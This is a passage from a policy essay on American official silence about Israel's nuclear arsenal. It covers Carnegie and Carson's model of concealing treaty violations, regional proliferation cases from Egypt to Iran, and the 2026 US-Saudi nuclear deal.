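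The United States could relax its own rule without waiting for Israel. Officials could cite public estimates and discuss their implications without giving the government's own assessment, as Rubio came close to doing in June. The Energy Department could publish its bulletin, and the Pentagon could stop blacking out sixty-year-old memoranda. An analyst like Doyle could mention Israel's weapons when writing about the 1973 war. None of this would require a presidential determination, so it would not trigger the aid laws. Israel would probably complain that Washington was going back on the understanding. But as far as anyone can tell, Nixon asked Israel to keep its weapons out of sight, and no known document shows him promising to punish Americans who mentioned them.

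## Why might concealing a nuclear programme protect a treaty?

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a government which wants a treaty to survive will sometimes do best to hide another country's breach of the rules. This general theory supports defenders of American silence, and it does not depend on sympathy for Israel.

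Most scholars of international agreements had assumed that exposing violations protects a treaty. They reasoned that a government caught breaking a rule faces sanctions and embarrassment, and may stop. Exposure would also reassure states that keep the rules, because they could expect to hear about any that don't. Arms inspections and human rights campaigns both rely on this reasoning, and Carnegie and Carson accept that it is often right.

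### How exposure can backfire

Carnegie and Carson draw on sociology to explain how hiding violations can protect a rule. In the middle of the last century, Erving Goffman and other sociologists noticed that people obey many rules partly because they think nearly everybody else does. A taxpayer who finds out that half his street evades tax learns that fewer people respect the rule than he thought, and that breaking it would damage his reputation less. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. In the nuclear case, a government that expected a bomb to make it an outcast discovers that another country has one and has suffered very little. This can weaken the government's restraint even if the other country is far away and poses no threat to it. The effect should be greatest when a rule is new and few states have accepted it. If governments already assume that cheating is common,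 one more example won't change their view.

The threat mechanism works through fear: a government that learns of a hostile neighbour's bomb may feel endangered and decide that it needs its own. Carnegie and Carson use the term "reactive violation" for a breach that one state commits because it has learned of another's. An Israeli bomb could in principle cause reactive violations in both ways, by frightening Egypt and by persuading a distant country such as Sweden that the new rule against nuclear weapons was not serious.

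### The enforcer's choice

Carnegie and Carson model this as a game between three states: an enforcer, a possible violator and an onlooker. The enforcer has good intelligence and wants as many states as possible to follow the rule. It watches the possible violator, whose actions the onlooker cannot see.

Chance determines whether the violator's need for the bomb is weak, with probability *p*, or strong. The onlooker knows *p* but not how strong the need is. The violator then decides whether to begin a programme. If it does, chance determines whether the enforcer can punish it severely, with probability *q*, or only mildly. The enforcer then either publishes its evidence or accepts a small loss to hide it. If exposed, the violator can give up the programme and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. Finally, the onlooker decides whether to build its own bomb.

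The onlooker gains *b* from having a bomb. It gains a further *d* if the violator has one too, because it can then defend itself. It also gains Ω for every state, itself included, that keeps the rule. If the violator has no bomb, the onlooker gets 2Ω by complying and Ω + *b* by arming, so it complies when Ω is larger than *b*. If the violator has a bomb, complying brings only Ω and arming brings *b* + *d*. Concealment can therefore make a difference only to an onlooker for which

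*b* < Ω < *b* + *d*

An onlooker with Ω between *b* and *b* + *d* is content without a bomb as long as its neighbour has none. The enforcer gains nothing by hiding the programme from other onlookers, because one with Ω smaller than *b* will arm regardless of what it hears, and one with Ω larger than *b* + *d* will never arm.

Carnegie and Carson derive their main prediction from this. The enforcer hides a programme when exposure would not make the violator give up the programme, and when the onlooker would arm if it knew about the programme but not if it were unsure. Otherwise, the enforcer makes the programme public.

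The onlooker can also draw conclusions from silence, which may mean that there is no programme or that the enforcer has found one it cannot stop. Concealment works only if the innocent explanation is likely enough:

*p*(Ω − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(Ω − *b* − *d*) > 0

An onlooker that hears nothing about its neighbour weighs what it gains by staying unarmed if the neighbour has no bomb against what it loses if the neighbour has a hidden one. In an invented example, staying unarmed gains the onlooker 1 in the first case and loses it 2 in the second, and the enforcer can punish severely half the time. The onlooker then stays unarmed only if it thinks the chance that its neighbour has little need for a bomb is better than even. A more suspicious onlooker arms even when it hears nothing, so the enforcer may as well publish what it knows.

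In an online appendix, Carnegie and Carson solve the game again for an onlooker that knows everyone's incentives. The onlooker can infer that its neighbour has a bomb, so concealment is never worthwhile.

Carnegie and Carson's formal model supports only part of their argument. They assume that the onlooker values each state's compliance equally, however many others comply. They acknowledge that this prevents the onlooker's willingness to comply from depending on how common cheating is, but the pessimism mechanism consists of that dependence. In the model, only the need for self-defence connects the onlooker's choice to the violator's. The model therefore supports the threat mechanism, while the case for pessimism rests on the sociology and the historical documents.

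### Thirteen programmes

To test the prediction, Carnegie and Carson looked at secret nuclear weapons programmes that were active after 1967 in countries that had not openly tested or declared a weapon. They left out Iran because its case was still open, and Yugoslavia because the important American documents are still secret. That left thirteen cases, with Iraq counted twice.

They call all of these programmes violations, although Israel broke no treaty. They use the word to mean the breach of a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, and argue that governments treated the ban on new nuclear arsenals as universal whether or not a country had signed the NPT. That argument is reasonable for later decades but a stretch for 1969, when the treaty had not yet come into force.

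For each case, they used American documents to judge whether officials expected the country to give in to pressure and whether those officials feared that others would copy it. They rated the risk of imitation as high if several neighbours seemed likely to respond or the treaty was in its fragile first decade.

| | Officials expected the country to give way | Officials did not expect it to give way |
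|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk that others would follow** | Publicised: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Concealed: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

South Korea fits the usual view that exposing a weapons programme helps to stop it. American officials concluded in 1975 that Seoul was seeking a bomb, and feared how Japan and North Korea would react. They thought pressure would succeed because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. They talked to the countries that might supply nuclear equipment, leaked the story to newspapers, and threatened Seoul's loans and military aid. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a plutonium separation plant, and that December it suspended the whole weapons programme.

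Brazil is a better test of the theory. American intelligence thought that Brazil would resist any pressure, yet Washington publicised Brazil's programme. Argentina was the only country likely to respond, and it was already talking to Brazil about nuclear matters. If American officials hid programmes simply to avoid looking weak when they could not stop them, we would expect them to have hidden Brazil's.

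A cynical explanation is that the United States decides whether to conceal a nuclear programme by whether the country is a friend or an enemy. Carnegie and Carson reply that Washington concealed the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and exposed those of South Korea and Taiwan, which were, though it did so through unattributed leaks. Their reply has some force, but several of the cases have other explanations or don't clearly show concealment. Washington wanted to expand its trade with Iraq in the 1980s, which was reason enough to keep quiet. Pakistan would have lost American aid if its programme had been exposed, and Carnegie and Carson concede that its case has more than one sufficient explanation. In 1977 the United States publicly took credit for stopping a South African test, which is hard to reconcile with concealing the programme. India set off its device openly in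 1974, so Washington could hide only its belief that weapons would follow.

All thirteen cases fit the prediction, but Carnegie and Carson coded the cases themselves, so the result deserves somewhat less weight. The secret papers they quote are more persuasive. A CIA study of December 1975 argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, other countries would be reacting to a suspicion rather than a certainty. Ten years later, an American intelligence assessment observed that the norm "may become psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". Neither paper was a public defence of the policy, so both were probably sincere. They are good evidence that officials believed in the two mechanisms, though the officials may have been wrong.

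### What the documents on Israel show

American officials worried about both mechanisms in Israel's case. On 7 February 1969 Henry Owen, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, listed the bad effects of a *known* Israeli nuclear capability. The first was that other countries able to build a bomb would be more likely to do so and less likely to sign the NPT. This is almost exactly the pessimism mechanism. In April Joseph Sisco wrote that the Arabs might seek Soviet nuclear protection until they could develop their own weapons. Kissinger's warning that public knowledge was almost as dangerous as possession also fits the theory.

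The fear that other countries would imitate Israel extended well beyond the Middle East. The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that officials were particularly worried about India, Japan and Sweden. The West German chancellor also mentioned a possible Israeli bomb when discussing his country's nuclear choices.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the prediction, that officials thought Israel would never give way. Carnegie and Carson rely mainly on Kissinger, who wrote that the United States could not force Israel to destroy any devices it already had. But the Pentagon thought that pressure would probably work, and the theory predicts that an enforcer who believed this would apply it. The theory explains Kissinger's advice better than it explains the government's collective judgement.

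The argument also depends on the enforcer caring about the treaty, but Nixon's doubts about the NPT are the best-documented part of his thinking. Carnegie and Carson reply that his support grew over time and that he would not have dared to wreck a treaty the rest of his government endorsed. That may help explain his silence in later years. In 1969, though, a president who did not much mind an Israeli bomb and wanted to avoid a row would have acted the same way as one protecting the treaty. The papers show that some of his officials wanted secrecy to protect the treaty, but not that Nixon did.

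### The price of concealment

Carnegie and Carson do not recommend concealment as a habit. If other governments know that the enforcer sometimes hides breaches, its silence no longer reassures them. They may suspect hidden programmes where there are none, and arm against them. The enforcer could promise to reveal every breach, but nobody would believe it, because it would have a strong reason to keep quiet about any programme it could not stop.

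The appendix sketches a repeated version of the game. In each round, the onlooker picks up some information from other sources and grows more certain about its neighbour. Eventually the enforcer can no longer persuade the onlooker by staying silent, and from then on does better to publish what it knows. By then the enforcer has also lost some of its power to deter, since potential violators have watched others go unpunished. On this account, concealment prevents more proliferation in the short run but weakens the treaty in the long run.

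An international inspectorate with less freedom to keep quiet might avoid this problem. Carnegie and Carson think American concealment, especially of Iraq's programme in the 1980s, was plausibly one reason governments strengthened the IAEA after 1991. It may have contributed, but the inspectors had also missed Iraq's programme themselves, and that embarrassment seems enough to explain the change.

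Concealment can also hurt the uninformed state. A government that worries most about its own defence would rather know about a hostile neighbour's bomb, even if the knowledge is bad for the treaty. An enforcer that hides the bomb encourages that government to stay unarmed on the basis of false information.

This simple sum illustrates the trade-off, but it is not Carnegie and Carson's model. Let *V* be the harm from the first arsenal and *C* the harm from each further one. Exposure makes the first country give up its arsenal with probability *h*; otherwise, *k* other countries start programmes. Concealment leaves the first arsenal in place, and the secret leaks with probability *l*. A leak leads to the same *k* programmes, plus *m* more because governments have learned that the enforcer covered up the first programme.

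Cost of exposure = (1 − *h*)(*V* + *kC*)

Cost of concealment = *V* + *l*(*k* + *m*)*C*

Suppose that every arsenal does the same harm (*V* = *C* = 1), one other country would follow (*k* = 1), the chance of a leak is 30 per cent (*l* = 0.3), and an exposed cover-up adds half a programme on average (*m* = 0.5). The expected harm from concealment is 1 + 0.3 × 1.5, or 1.45. The expected harm from exposure is 2(1 − *h*), which is lower only if the chance of reversing the programme (*h*) is above 27.5 per cent. Officials who put that chance at one in five would therefore expect to do less harm by keeping quiet.

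If the chance of a leak rises to 90 per cent, the expected harm from concealment is 2.35. The expected harm from exposure is at most 2, even with no chance of reversal, so exposure is always the better choice at that leak risk. If there is no chance of reversal, concealment is better only when *l* is below *k*/(*k* + *m*), which is two-thirds with these numbers. The calculation leaves out delay, which matters because a leak after ten years may do less harm than one after ten days.

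Among the arguments against settling for secrecy, Kissinger wrote in July 1969 that it would make the United States complicit in Israel's possession of nuclear weapons and leave "an indefensible record". He thought that, if the cover-up were exposed, the United States would find it hard to defend that record to the world while professing to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

### A secret that leaked

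The chance of a leak turned out to be close to 100 per cent. On 18 July 1970, less than ten months after Nixon met Meir, the *New York Times* reported that the United States assumed Israel had an atomic bomb or the parts for one. The CIA's accidental disclosure followed later in the decade, and Vanunu's photographs in 1986. With *l* near 1, the calculation favours exposure. Carnegie and Carson's repeated game also implies that the silence should have ended long ago, but it continues.

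Carnegie and Carson have never dealt very convincingly with the 1970 leak. In slides for a 2014 talk, they wrote that concealment had worked, with no major leaks until the 1980s. Their 2018 article discusses the 1970 leak but still counts Israel as a case of concealment, because Washington had intended to keep the secret. That is a sensible way to study what officials wanted, but it doesn't show whether the secret was still protecting the treaty. They also point out that their theory requires only enough doubt among foreign leaders or their publics to affect decisions, not total ignorance. American officials expected some news to leak and hoped to delay other countries' weapons by five to ten years. This makes the early silence reasonable but cannot explain silence in 2026.

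A deeper problem with concealment is that it keeps other states in doubt about an arsenal that can deter them only if they believe it exists. Israel therefore needed Egypt to infer from the silence that the weapons existed, while the United States needed Egypt to remain unsure. Kissinger also saw this problem, warning that the arrangement would let Israel show the world "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking any pledge.

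A better explanation for the long silence is that official acknowledgement has consequences of its own, even when the facts are already known. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) develops this argument in relation to secret military interventions. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones every day, and as many as 30,000 Russians took part, according to CIA reports described in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019). The American government knew this from its intelligence but did not tell the public, who might have demanded a wider war. Carson argues that leaders may go on ignoring an intervention even after it has become an open secret. As long as neither government confirms the story, no leader has to respond officially, and each can see that the other wants to limit the conflict.

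Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that customary international law develops from state practice, and that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of that practice. Similarly, an unconfirmed arsenal is a poor precedent for other countries that want nuclear weapons.

In Israel's case, the argument is that an Egyptian president can believe Israel has the bomb and do nothing about it until an announcement forces him to respond in public. *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, gives this some support. It describes how Egypt has sometimes tried to reverse Israel's capability and at other times played it down or dismissed it in public. Egypt could hardly dismiss the arsenal if Israel had declared it.

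Suppose the secret is certain to leak, but an unconfirmed leak leads to only 0.4 further programmes instead of 1.5. Concealment then results in 1.4 programmes, including the first, and exposure is better only if it has more than a 30 per cent chance of reversing the first programme. Staying silent can therefore result in fewer programmes than exposure even when everybody knows the secret, provided that governments respond much more strongly to an admission than to a well-sourced newspaper story.

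But this theory differs from the one in the 2018 article. In Carnegie and Carson's game, the onlooker acts on what it believes, and an official statement matters only if it changes that belief. Once the onlooker is certain, the enforcer should publish. For acknowledgement to matter separately, Carnegie and Carson would have to add the onlooker's own public, which punishes leaders for ignoring an admitted threat. They hint at this in a footnote about Arab opinion but leave it out of the model.

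The argument has gaps. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a discussion of Carson's book, the political scientist Dan Reiter asks why the "fig leaf of public denial" matters so much when everyone knows what is going on, and finds that the book leaves this largely unexplained. Another participant, Jessica Weeks, points out that a leader who keeps quiet about a threat risks looking weak. The Korean comparison is also imperfect, because Washington and Moscow both wanted silence and needed it for only three years. Egypt's diplomats have complained about Israel's weapons for decades, though one would expect them to do so less often if their government were relying on the lack of confirmation to avoid the subject. Perhaps they feel free to complain because nobody expects them to do more. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity* also argues that the arsenal, though undeclared, still drove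 Iraq towards a bomb and several Arab states towards chemical weapons.

The nearest comparison to an Israeli acknowledgement is one by India and Pakistan. In a 1991 study that Carnegie and Carson quote in their appendix, the arms control specialist Lewis Dunn predicted that if the two countries openly acknowledged their nuclear programmes, this would probably set off an all-out nuclear competition between them and might tempt Brazil's military to revive its own programme for prestige.

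India tested and declared its weapons in May 1998. Pakistan had known for years what India could do and had its own bomb ready, but it first tested only after India did, later that month, under heavy public pressure and despite American pleas. Brazil, the kind of distant country that was supposed to lose faith in the rules, joined the NPT that September. India's tests also proved that its weapons worked, which an announcement alone would not do, and Pakistan already had a bomb to test. Still, India's public act forced a response from its neighbouring rival that private knowledge had not. If the Middle East is similar, an Israeli announcement would matter most to an enemy that was already close to a bomb.

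## Did tolerating Israel's arsenal limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

No other country in the Middle East is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon since Israel did, although Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran have all sought one or come under serious suspicion of doing so. Defenders of the American silence count this as a success. But the silence contributed to this record only if at least one of these governments, most plausibly Egypt's, wanted a bomb because of Israel, could have got one, and held back because nobody had officially confirmed that Israel had one.

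### Egypt

Egypt had more reason than any other country to match Israel. It was the leading Arab power, and it fought Israel in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. It set up an atomic energy authority in the mid-1950s and started a two-megawatt Soviet research reactor at Inshas, near Cairo, in 1961. The reactor was far too small to make enough plutonium for a bomb in any reasonable time.

When the news about Dimona broke in December 1960, President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that if Israel built a bomb, Egypt would get one, whatever it took. He also threatened to attack first. Over the next few years Egypt reportedly asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear help, but neither gave any. It also negotiated with Western companies for a power reactor big enough to produce plutonium as a by-product. The American firm Westinghouse was the preferred bidder by 1966, but Egypt had not arranged the money when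 war broke out in June 1967. After its defeat Egypt could not afford the reactor.

Nasser's interest in a bomb was greatest before Nixon and Meir reached their understanding, and his programme had stalled two years before they met, so their silence cannot have stopped it. He was also reacting to news reports about an unfinished reactor that Israel said was for peaceful purposes. This counts against the idea that Arab governments respond only to an official admission.

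American reassurance may have done more than silence to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in those years. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations told Nasser that visitors to Dimona had found no weapons work. That finding was misleading, but it gave him a reason to wait.

Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the first day it could, but its diplomats held back ratification for more than twelve years in the hope of bringing Israel into the treaty. In the mid-1970s President Anwar Sadat still said that Egypt would find a way to get nuclear weapons if Israel introduced them. But he ratified the treaty in February 1981 without getting anything from Israel in return.

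By then Egypt's leaders can have had little doubt about the Israeli arsenal, which American newspapers had been reporting for a decade. Sadat had other reasons to ratify. He had made peace with Israel in 1979 and was getting the Sinai back. The United States was rearming his forces and paying for much of it. He also wanted to buy nuclear power stations, and Western suppliers were much more willing to sell them to treaty members.

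If Israel had declared its weapons in 1980, Sadat would have found it much harder to explain to Egyptians why he was renouncing the bomb for good, especially as most Arab governments had already broken with him over the peace treaty. He might well have put off ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he is very unlikely to have started a weapons programme, because Egypt had no suitable reactor, its army depended on American supplies, and Israeli troops still held the last third of the Sinai. Israel's silence probably had some value in making it easier for Egypt to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Egypt would probably not have built a bomb anyway.

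Egypt has stayed in the treaty since, although it has refused further arms control agreements while Israel remains outside. President Hosni Mubarak shelved the plans for nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 2005 the IAEA criticised Egypt for failing to report some past uranium experiments, but it did not find a weapons programme.

### Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran

The best evidence that Israel's arsenal led another country to seek a bomb comes from Iraq. Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and bought a large research reactor, known as Osirak, from France in the mid-1970s. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki studied recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. They found that he wanted a bomb largely to cancel out Israel's, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war to retake lost land without Israel being able to threaten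 them with nuclear weapons. He also wanted to compete with Iran and lead the Arab world, among other motives. But he came to this view of Israel's arsenal while neither Israel nor the United States acknowledged it, so their silence did not keep it from motivating Iraq to seek a bomb.

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, sent his deputy to China in 1970 to ask about buying a bomb, but the Chinese refused. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 but kept looking for a bomb, and from the late 1990s it bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Qaddafi had said that the Arabs needed a bomb because Israel had one. Yet in December 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, he gave up his weapons program in return for an end to Libya's isolation. Israel's arsenal had not changed, so by then it evidently mattered less to him than sanctions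 and his own safety.

Much less is known about Syria's motives. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building in the country's eastern desert had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and American intelligence officials said North Korea had helped build it. President Bashar al-Assad's government always denied this, and no documents explaining its reasons have come out. Israel is the obvious motive, since Syria had lost the Golan Heights in 1967 and could not match the Israeli army. But Syria had relied on chemical weapons for decades to offset that weakness, so it is unclear why it decided in the 2000s that it needed more.

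Israel's arsenal explains little about how Iran's nuclear programme began. The Shah, who started it and took Iran into the NPT, was on good terms with Israel. The revolutionary government revived the programme during the 1980–88 war with Iraq, which used poison gas against Iranian troops, and bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987. It had most reason to fear Iraq, and later the United States. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped organised work on a weapon in 2003, the year American troops removed Saddam. Iranian officials often bring up Israel's bomb, but mostly to argue that the non-proliferation rules are unfair. Israel has become a much stronger motive since it began attacking Iran directly.

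### Three bargains about testing

American policy looks better when judged by a more modest standard. Even if it failed to discourage Israel's neighbours from seeking nuclear weapons, it may have kept Israel itself from going further.

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, dispute the common view that the United States did little to keep the bomb from Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. They find that it tried to stop all three and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as nuclear tests. A related summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme in Washington, describes the 1969 understanding as the first of three such deals, followed by those with Pakistan and South Africa.

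In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews by specialists, Brands explains that building a bomb is only one step towards introducing it. A policy that has failed to stop a government from building a bomb may still stop it from testing the bomb, passing it on or using it.

| Country | When Washington turned to limiting the programme | How far the country complied | What happened in the end |
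|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1969 | No admitted test and no declaration | The understanding still holds |
| South Africa | 1977, after satellites found a test site in the Kalahari desert | No admitted test and no declaration while it had the weapons | It scrapped its weapons in 1990–91 and revealed them in 1993 |
| Pakistan | Early 1980s, when aid resumed because of the war in Afghanistan | No test for well over a decade, but Khan's network sold its technology abroad | It tested and declared its weapons in May 1998 |

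South Africa gave up its six bombs when it lost its reasons for having them. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) dates their scrapping to 1990–91. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and the white government was preparing to give up power.

Pakistan kept its promise not to test until India tested. By then Washington had little left to take away, since it had stopped most aid in 1990. President Bill Clinton offered Pakistan a generous package not to test, but it tested anyway.

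Israel has never been in South Africa's position or Pakistan's. It still sees threats to its existence, so it has not wanted to disarm as South Africa did. No enemy has tested a bomb and put Israel under pressure to respond. American aid has never stopped, so Israel has always had something to lose by breaking its silence. Israel also has its own reasons for staying silent, whereas Pakistan did so mainly to satisfy Washington. An Iranian nuclear test would be the first real trial of Israel's understanding with Washington, and Pakistan's example suggests that Israel would face great pressure at home to respond publicly.

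The ban on transfers was the least effective. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, although how much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. Iran and Libya, both enemies of Israel, therefore got their start in enrichment from a country whose bomb programme Washington had decided to tolerate. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to that programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Israel is not known to have passed a weapon to anybody, though it sold tritium to South Africa in the 1970s.

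Reviewers of Rabinowitz and Miller's article disagree about how much credit Washington deserves. Brands thinks that American pressure helped keep South Africa's weapons hidden and may have prevented a more open introduction of nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, suspects that the United States would have pushed harder, for instance by making the Phantom sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT, if the countries in the article had been less useful to it. The historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that the United States put Cold War strategy ahead of non-proliferation whenever the two conflicted.

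Macdonald's suspicion fits what is known about 1969, when several of Nixon's officials wanted to use the Phantom jets as leverage and he refused. But that suspicion concerns the effort to stop Israel from getting the bomb, and Rabinowitz and Miller have a stronger case about what came afterwards. Nixon asked Israel not to test, and it has not openly tested in the 57 years since. Israel would have had good reasons not to test even if nobody had asked, so Nixon's request doesn't fully explain its restraint.

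### Bombing reactors

Some people think that Israel is still the region's only nuclear power because it bombs its rivals' nuclear sites, and that American silence has had little to do with it.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli pilots flying American F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now called the Begin doctrine. On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the attack, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel's use of force to protect its nuclear monopoly had thus drawn the Council's attention to the programme that Washington wanted to keep out of view. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure that it contained no sanctions, and Israel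 ignored it.

Whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it had the opposite effect. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors were watching it. After the raid, Saddam set up a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Defenders of the raid answer that the French would have left eventually, and that Saddam might have had plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both sides may be partly right, since the raid closed one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. Iraq's programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, through the war itself and the inspections that followed.

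Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007 is the clearest success. The reactor had not started up, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. Israel did not admit to the attack until March 2018. Its leaders thought Assad would be less likely to retaliate if they did not humiliate him in public, and he did not retaliate. His government cleared the site and said Israel had hit an unused military building. This is some of the best evidence from the region that a leader may tolerate something as long as nobody makes him acknowledge it. But a single raid is easier to ignore than an arsenal that exists for decades, and Assad was also too weak to want a war.

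Bombing is a good explanation for why Syria never built nuclear weapons, but only a partial one for Iraq. It does not explain why Egypt never built them, since Israel never attacked its reactors. Nor does it explain Libya's case, though Qaddafi may have feared an American invasion. Iran is the largest test of the Begin doctrine, and its outcome is still unknown.

### The wars with Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

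One enrichment plant may have survived the bombing. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen it. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites either. Before the attacks, outsiders had a fairly good idea of how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. The programme is almost certainly much smaller now, but outsiders know much less about it.

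The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 30 November that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. The US Navy is blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz. PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026), published on 5 December, described the war as having no end in sight. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) said the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

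Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November, but pressure to leave has grown since the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council on 9 September. By 20 September, lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a senior lawmaker, Qashqavi, questioned what use the treaty was after attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. On 23 November another senior lawmaker, Azizi, said that several bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, and Tehran has an interest in making the threat sound serious. Parliament has talked about withdrawal for years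 without going through with it.

An Israeli declaration would now make little difference to Iran, even though a hostile neighbour not far from having a bomb is the kind of country to which it ought to matter most. Iran's politicians are arguing about air raids. They would learn nothing new about Israel from a declaration, and it could hardly alarm them more than the killing of their supreme leader did. If Iran does build a bomb, American silence about Israel's arsenal will have had very little to do with it.

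The wars also complicate the case for force. Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and bombing has destroyed most of its enrichment capacity. But it may still have the uranium, it has a much stronger motive to build a weapon, and inspectors cannot check what it is doing. Iraq was in a similar position after 1981, except that it did not yet know how to enrich uranium, as Iran does now.

### Saudi Arabia and Turkey

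Saudi leaders have publicly named an Iranian bomb, rather than Israel's arsenal, as what would make them want their own. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in March 2018 that his country did not want nuclear weapons but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. His foreign minister repeated the point that June, and in 2022 a later foreign minister said that "all bets are off" if Iran got a working weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) includes all three statements and says that there is no evidence of secret Saudi weapons work.

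Saudi Arabia has lived near Israel's bomb for more than fifty years without a known nuclear weapons programme of its own, yet it talks about acquiring a bomb if Iran does. Supporters of opacity could say that this is because Israel has never flaunted its weapons. A simpler explanation is that the Saudis regard Iran as a threat and do not expect Israel to attack them. If so, they care more about which country has a bomb than about whether that country admits to having it.

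The United States may now help Saudi Arabia acquire some of the technology for making a bomb. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium up to 20 per cent. That is well above the level most power stations use, and reaching it takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, notes that enrichment would first depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense.

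Washington also dropped its usual demand that Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that helps the IAEA look for undeclared work. Extra inspections will cover only the sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association therefore thinks the deal will make a Saudi bomb more likely. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, called it "the starting gun for a Middle East nuclear arms race", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The administration replies that its own safeguards arrangement is an adequate substitute. The deal would also give Washington more influence over a programme the Saudis might otherwise build with Russian or Chinese help.

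The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. On 3 December AGSI expected it to take effect later that month, though the new Congress could make it hard to carry out. Trump has insisted that the Saudis first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

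In September 2019 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told a meeting of his party that he could not accept a world in which some countries had nuclear missiles and Turkey could not have them. He named Israel as a near neighbour that frightened others with its weapons. Turkey belongs to the NPT and to NATO, has American nuclear bombs on its soil, and has no known weapons programme. Erdoğan was speaking to supporters and may have meant little by it, but he was evidently able to use Israel's arsenal as an argument even though Israel has not declared it.

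### One case

Israel has never declared its weapons, so nobody can compare the Middle East with and without a declaration. Over the same period, the peace with Egypt, American aid, the Gulf War and more than four decades of air raids and sabotage probably all made it less likely that another country in the region would get the bomb, so the effect of Israel's silence is hard to isolate.

For this reason, the fact that no second country in the Middle East has the bomb is weaker evidence that silence helps prevent proliferation than its defenders suppose. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of this outcome was 80 per cent if silence helps and 60 per cent if it makes no difference, someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that silence helps at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. Any similarly close pair of numbers would change people's views only slightly.

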